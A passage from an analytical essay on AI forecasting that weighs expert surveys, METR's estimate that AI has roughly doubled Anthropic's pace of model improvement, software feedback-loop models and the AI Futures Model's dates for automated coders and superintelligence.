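For superintelligence, 33% is at most a ceiling. LEAP's AGI only has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, whereas superintelligence has to be far better than the best humans, so it should come later or, at the earliest, at the same time. (There are exceptions. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product that costs no more than five times as much as human labour, so a superintelligence that a company kept secret, or that was extremely expensive to run, wouldn't count as AGI.)

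The time from AGI to superintelligence determines how far the answer falls below the ceiling. If it always took one year, AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2045, and the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2046 would be about 31%. The chance is lower if the step takes as long as researchers in 2023 expected, with a 10% chance of it happening within two years and 60% within thirty. AGI arriving in 2030 would then leave sixteen years for the step, compared with only two if it arrived in 2044. Adding up the possibilities year by year for the same AGI dates, again with straight lines between the known points, gives about 8%.

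Multiplying medians is also only approximate, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose the panel had three members:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2046, if it comes before 2100 | AGI by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Carl | 20% | 41% | 8% |

The medians of the first two columns, 80% and 41%, multiply to 33%, yet the median panellist's own probability of AGI by 2046 is 8%. The real error is probably much smaller, since people who think AGI is likely also tend to expect it soon. If the panellists ranked in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians would give the exact answer. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panellist's answers and then taking the median.

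### Who answers

People who expect AGI in 2100 are unlikely to spend their careers on its dangers, so a summit of AI safety leaders selects for people who expect it early. They may still be right, and some of them presumably joined the field because the evidence for early dates persuaded them. But the 59 people already shared important beliefs before they arrived, so their forecasts are not 59 independent pieces of evidence.

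A broad sample of researchers has the opposite weakness. Only 7.6% of the people in the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey didn't mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the subject, which seems right. But it also means most of the answers came from people who were forming their opinions as they answered. Knowing how to train a neural network is useful background, but it isn't practice at forecasting. There seems to be no large group of people who have thought hard about the question and weren't selected for their views on it.

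About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues paid participants and told them little about the topic beforehand, so that people with strong views would be no more likely to respond. They found no sign of a large bias in who took part. Still, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys the possibility that researchers as a profession are unusually hopeful about their own field.

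Experts also expect faster progress than the public does. LEAP asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Some of the experts work in the AI industry and have an interest in its success, but self-interest can't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting records and not for work in AI, said 2028.

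### When events overtake the forecast

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI had solved several famous ones by the end of 2026. LEAP's experts were closer, but their forecast was still late. In August and September 2025, they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly. AI solved one about a year after the forecast. The experts' estimates varied widely, with a quarter of them giving at least 81% and another quarter no more than 30%.

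Experts do not always underestimate AI. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with forecasts from 2016, 15 had a later expected date. Experts' forecasts for human-level AI also tend to change suddenly rather than gradually. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

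LEAP collected its AGI dates before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the next wave may show a similar jump. Anyone using the 2050 date today should probably move it earlier without waiting for that wave. There is no good rule for how much earlier, because mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation.

Recent accuracy helps less than one might hope in choosing which forecasters to believe, because people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores will lead to. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. Taken together, the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Their median date for AI better than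 humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is only weak support for that date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well.

### Forecasts of what the panel will say

Survey results can be misreported as answers to a question that wasn't asked. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's first report, originally presented this figure as the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after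 critics pointed out the error.

The difference can be large. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal imagines an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability, by mistake, if it isn't. The expert should then expect the panel to choose "rapid" with probability 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%, compared with the 23% chance the expert gives to rapid progress itself.

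Asking experts to predict what share of the panel will choose an answer makes things worse, because the best prediction then depends on the scoring. Suppose an expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the square of the error, as it did in LEAP, the best answer is the average weighted by the probability of each outcome, 36%. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, after more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

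The panel's later answers also suggest that 23% isn't a probability in the ordinary sense. Wave 8 implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). The rapid scenario can hardly be more likely than that, since it also includes physical tasks and its deadline is nine years earlier. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing an average with medians. Part may also come from the phrase "best matching", because progress well short of the rapid scenario could still be closer to it than to the moderate one.

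The institute asked the question this way because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Nobody could then objectively score a direct forecast, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, of the institute, added that even an expert who stubbornly sees rapid progress whatever happens can make a useful prediction about how colleagues will vote. Karger also objected to the attention the error received, since the report had five main findings and each rested on several pieces of evidence.

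titotal accepts that scoring matters and that the error doesn't undermine the whole report, but argues that one question can't separate an expert's view of AI from the expert's view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might trust the panel and think progress is a toss-up, or might think the panellists will vote at random. The proposed remedy is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and then add a second question that the institute can score. This seems clearly better, and it would cost only a few minutes of each panellist's time.

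Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. People who expected less progress than that had no scenario to choose, and the descriptions may have nudged everyone towards predicting faster progress. A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute replied that most of the slow scenario seemed close to what AI could already do in 2025. Measuring the effect of the descriptions would require giving a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, as Grace and colleagues did with their question wordings.

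Summaries can lose important detail even when the survey question is good. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that the institute's summary of Wave 5 made superforecasters seem bullish about AI beating their benchmark, and argued that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the matter, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

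For the AGI question in Wave 8, experts estimated when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, so their answers also depended on how quickly they thought the panel would agree. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, and thinks colleagues would take five years to agree that it exists, should answer 2050. People have been arguing about whether AGI is already here since at least 2025, so such a delay is plausible. The dates the panel expects for AGI itself may be a few years earlier than the published ones.

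## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is speeding up its own development, forecasts based on past progress will predict superintelligence too late. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The faster pace has reasonable support, but its cause is much less certain, partly because Anthropic kept most of the key evidence secret.

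### The software feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement could run on software alone. Better training methods and data, and more efficient ways to run a model, give a company more capable artificial researchers, or more copies of them on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software again. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the software feedback loop. Loops that run through chip factories would be slower because factories take time to build. The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model.

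Ideas also get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so the loop could either speed up or slow down. In a simple model, the level of the software, A, depends on all the research effort so far, R:

A = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times the software doubles when accumulated effort doubles once. If r is 1.2, each doubling of the software takes about 1.78 times as much effort as the one before. But AI supplies the effort in proportion to A, so software that is twice as good supplies it twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.89 times as long as the last (1.78 ÷ 2). If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much effort and about 1.19 times as long. In general, the multiplier on time is 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which is below 1 whenever r is above 1.

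These multipliers compound. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first one took three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 4,500 years |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Forethought's range for r, and its best estimate is 1.2. The bottom row isn't a forecast, since companies would also add chips and staff in the meantime. The evidence comes from how much research past improvements took. Across several areas of AI, Epoch AI found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input, so r could easily be above or below 1. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own at about 50%,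 leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

Even an accelerating feedback loop would eventually end. Forethought guesses, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. It also takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration would stop after a thousandfold gain.

The equation leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, and better software doesn't add chips. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that a company with a fixed supply of chips has to quadruple its researchers' output of ideas to double its research effort. Software that is twice as good would then increase research effort only about 1.4 times. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, and the loop would accelerate only if r were above 2. This adjustment may be too large for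 Forethought's figure, which counts only thinking as the input and so may already account for the limited supply of chips.

A shortage of chips could also stop the loop. If testing each idea takes a thousand chips for a day, a company with ten thousand chips can test only ten ideas a day, however quickly its AI comes up with them. Choosing better ideas or testing them on small models would help, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. How to interpret what happened at Anthropic depends heavily on whether experiments are this kind of bottleneck.

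### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. These details come from the website Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

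The public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results on many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit the results, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier slope.

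METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

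Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A third possibility is that Anthropic really is speeding up more than other companies. In that case, the higher figure is the better guide to when the first superintelligence will arrive, since only one company has to build it. If the earlier scores are too low, the lower figure is safer to use.

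Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models make it hard to defend the view that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family, with no change in the underlying trend, though the public models alone could reasonably be read that way. A mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can't count on another jump like that every year.

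METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess. If the pace has doubled, that share would mean AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

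Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims in the assessment, but without those details it is also one of the hardest to evaluate from outside.

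Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. That is plausible, and METR staff had much better information than their critics. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. This evidence should move an outsider somewhat towards METR's view, but less than it would if it were public.

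METR also disclosed some awkward facts about the process. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the main estimate is wrong, and the company's incentives conflicted. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down.

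Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

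### What AI companies measure themselves

OpenAI publishes more about how its researchers use AI than about how fast its models improve. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures how much the agents work, not how much they achieve. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

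Figures from November give a better idea of what the agents can do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. These success rates don't translate directly into a speedup, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if someone can quickly see that it has failed.

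Anthropic has similar measures from earlier in the year. By June, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The second measure is more interesting because research consists largely of such choices.

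Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa had to assume that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and the assumption looks generous, since AI makes long programs very easy to write.

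Controlled experiments would provide better evidence than these figures, but they have become difficult to run. In the first half of 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. It began a new experiment that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

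A newer study design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI and varying the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, chosen so that success could be timed. Still, it is some of the cleanest evidence that newer models help researchers much more than slightly older ones did.

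### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in several steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.)

If training compute and better software had contributed equally to past progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

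Software research needs both people and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old trend, researchers have to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months researchers have to be faster still. Cotra estimates that they need to be roughly ten times faster, but stresses that the true requirement could be much higher or lower.

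Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Giving every researcher nine assistants would achieve less, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Cotra was struck that Anthropic's staff reported a similar speedup, of about twelve times, from the latest internal models.

The staff's estimate is too unreliable for that agreement to be impressive. It comes from informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat program, in which people answered with emoji, and METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that a more formal staff survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research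 had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

### Other explanations for the doubling

Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before writing *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. His later doubts are mostly about the cause of the acceleration. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks AI caused much less of the speedup.

Tadepalli's first possible explanation is faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips for experiments, so Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" if Anthropic hadn't. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In this model, if computing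 power for experiments grew at twice its trend rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Cotra's calculation had assumed that computing power for experiments stayed on trend.

Tadepalli also thinks the speedups that staff report are too large to believe. He had earlier used a figure of seven times, which in the same model makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. But if AI made everyone seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. The 98% fits a rule in which making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 (seven squared) times the staff, because people on large teams slow each other down. Under that rule, a forty-ninth of the staff, or about 2%, could do the work of the full staff if each person were seven times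 faster.

OpenAI did ask its researchers a question of this kind, for the November edition of *Research acceleration*. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use current frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. By the rule above, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. In Greenblatt's model, this makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli suspects the true effect is larger, but not much larger. He also plausibly explains why people report such high numbers. He wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours, and thinks it would have taken a week without AI. Someone in a hurry might report that fivefold speedup as typical, though it came from one unusual job.

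The survey is the best evidence for his side, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers may get less from AI than Anthropic's do. People may also be reluctant to say that they'd trade away colleagues, although the answers about computing power imply much the same speedup. GPT-5.2 is nearly the right baseline for this purpose, even if it leaves out the help that older models already gave. METR's acceleration is relative to a period that ended in October 2025, so only the help that AI has added since then can explain it.

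Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects, 1.24 for experiments and about 1.11 for AI, gives roughly 1.4. That matches METR's figure for all developers and is well below its figure for Anthropic. The match could easily be a coincidence, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast the company's computing power for experiments grew. But modest causes could produce an acceleration at the low end of METR's range, while 1.9 would require something more.

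Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so METR's assessment may contain an answer to Tadepalli that the public can't read. The two explanations, AI and experiments, can also overlap. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused part of the gain from those chips. The distinction matters more for predicting future progress than for assigning credit. A speedup that comes from better artificial researchers can continue on the existing chips, at least for a while, but one that depends on ever more experiments will slow down when the company can't get chips fast enough.

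Tadepalli also argues that if AI help were decisive, a company with weaker internal models shouldn't have been able to catch up, as Google DeepMind did. Many people, including him, had stopped counting it among the leading developers because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull further ahead. Then Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, which did very well on benchmarks. Its own results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic.

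This is decent evidence that no company has secured a lasting lead, but weaker evidence about whether AI speeds up research. Google has enormous computing resources and a large research staff, and its researchers use AI too. Tadepalli also concedes that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may not have closed.

### From faster research to superintelligence

We can't tell from a doubled pace whether r is above or below 1. The equation applies to a company where AI does nearly all the research, and no company has reached that point. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Progress can speed up for years just because AI takes over more of the work, and then slow down once there is little left to take over. Forethought expects an initial speedup from automation whether or not the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating afterwards.

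The coming year should still be informative because of Cotra's point about easy ideas. These ideas run out sooner at the new pace, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more each month just to keep progress at double the old rate. If the pace holds through 2027 without unusual growth in computing power, Tadepalli's explanation will be hard to defend. A fall back towards the old trend would suggest that Mythos was mostly a one-off jump, or that the extra experiments had caused much of the speedup.

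AECI also measures only well-specified tasks, where models are strongest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, included tasks that demand more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR had reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. In a summary published with the model's release, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

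Judging well what to study may be the last part of AI research that people hand over to AI, and a company can't fully automate the research until AI can do it. Claude's score at choosing next steps has risen, which suggests that this ability is improving, but choosing the next step in a project someone else designed is much easier than deciding which project deserves a year of work.

A sustained speedup could bring superintelligence years sooner even if AI research were never fully automated. If superintelligence were twenty years of research away in December 2026 at the old pace, it would arrive at the end of 2046. At 1.4 times that pace it would arrive in early 2041, and at twice the pace at the end of 2036. But these dates assume that research inside AI companies is the only constraint. If AI also needs years of experience in hospitals, courts and factories, faster research alone won't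 shorten that part of the wait.

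## Dates derived from models and from individual judgement

Some forecasters estimate dates from trends in AI's abilities instead of polling experts. The most elaborate attempt is the AI Futures Model, whose authors publish their assumptions and revise them every few months. Their estimates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Some of that movement came from new evidence about AI, but much came from changes to the model and to the authors' guesses.

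### How the AI Futures Model works

In older models, forecasters estimated how much computing it would take to match or train a human brain, then worked out when developers could afford that much. Cotra used this method in 2020 and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson added the help that AI gives to AI research and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project extrapolated AI's measured performance at programming instead of using the brain as a reference.

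The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the AC's date came from METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The forecasters guess what time horizon an AC would need, then extrapolate the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will reach it.

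*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that, as of April, Kokotajlo guessed that an AC needs a horizon of one year at an 80% success rate and that horizons double every four months. In May, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos at about three hours. Going from three hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 9.4 doublings, so at four months each the AC would arrive in mid-2029. It would arrive in mid-2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, or in early 2031 if each took 10% longer.

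A decent argument for ever-shorter doublings is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend has to shoot upwards at some point. But nobody knows when, and the full model is even more sensitive to this assumption than the simple sum. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one parameter that governs this assumption could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

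The starting point is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from the author's earlier expectation of about 4 times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the time horizon is two to three times shorter than on METR's tasks. A 20-fold difference is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half at Kokotajlo's rate, so a forecaster's choice of tasks matters nearly as much as the trend.

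In August the group added a more direct measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are that uplift is 2 today, uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the AC arrives in May 2028.

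This calculation is much less fragile. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift, and even that would delay the AC only until the spring of 2030. The weakest input is the doubling time. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Part of that rise came from Mythos being unusually good for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The survey figures may be inflated, but inflation alone wouldn't produce a fast trend unless it was growing.

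The third way to date the AC uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to an AC. In late 2025 the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth simply continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's whole output, at the end of 2031. The forecasters thought this extrapolation somewhat silly but gave it some weight.

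After the AC, the model tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AC whose taste matches that of the best human researcher is a SAR. Taste matters because automated coding makes experiments quick to write but doesn't increase the supply of chips for running them, so a company that is short of chips has to run better experiments.

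Research effort, E, is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Software efficiency, S, then improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E

where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. This is the software feedback loop from the previous section in another form, with β equal to 1/r. If AI's taste improves quickly enough to outrun the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips and no further gains in coding. If it doesn't, the explosion fizzles until the company gets more chips.

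Three more milestones follow the SAR. The first, a Superintelligent AI Researcher, is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The next two are TED-AI and superintelligence. The model is weakest on these because it tracks ability at AI research and converts that into general ability using what its developers call a "very rough" translation. Tadepalli's objection that general ability may depend on things outside AI research applies to this conversion.

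One run of the model gives one date for each milestone. To get a distribution, the forecasters give every uncertain input a range of values, draw one value from each range, run the model, and repeat many times. If 30% of the runs reach an AC by the end of 2028, the model's probability for that date is 30%. Each forecaster chooses their own ranges and their own weights for the three dating methods, then adjusts the result by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought a 70% probability of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Lifland moves the dates later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and good training data might run short.

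These were the adjusted forecasts for the AC in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three start at almost the same date and end forty years apart. They are based on the same model, so the difference comes from the guesses fed into it and the adjustments made afterwards.

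Kokotajlo was struck that the three dating methods gave nearly the same answer. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but one person chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, though they tried to choose the values before looking at the results. Lifland did look at one set of results before choosing inputs for uplift.

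### The update of November 2026

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic cast doubt on these forecasts. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

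They then dated the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the speedup that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much extra speedup each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
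| Davidson's toy model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the simple methods are conservative because they leave out any further acceleration from automation. But the second method relies on what staff say about their own productivity, as does the December date in the fourth. (The July date instead assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so all of the speedup is recent.) Davidson's model assumes that the software loop accelerates by itself, which Forethought considers about as likely as not. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one company. For these reasons, the agreement of five of the six methods on 2027 is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements would be.

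The forecasters got the date in the last row by using only the model runs that fit the observed speedup. Suppose the August model produced 1,000 runs and in 40 of them AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The forecasters would discard the other 960 and read the date of the SAR from those 40. This is a sensible way to learn from evidence if the model is right and the measurement is accurate. But METR's estimate came with a wide range, and conditioning on 1.7 treats it as exact.

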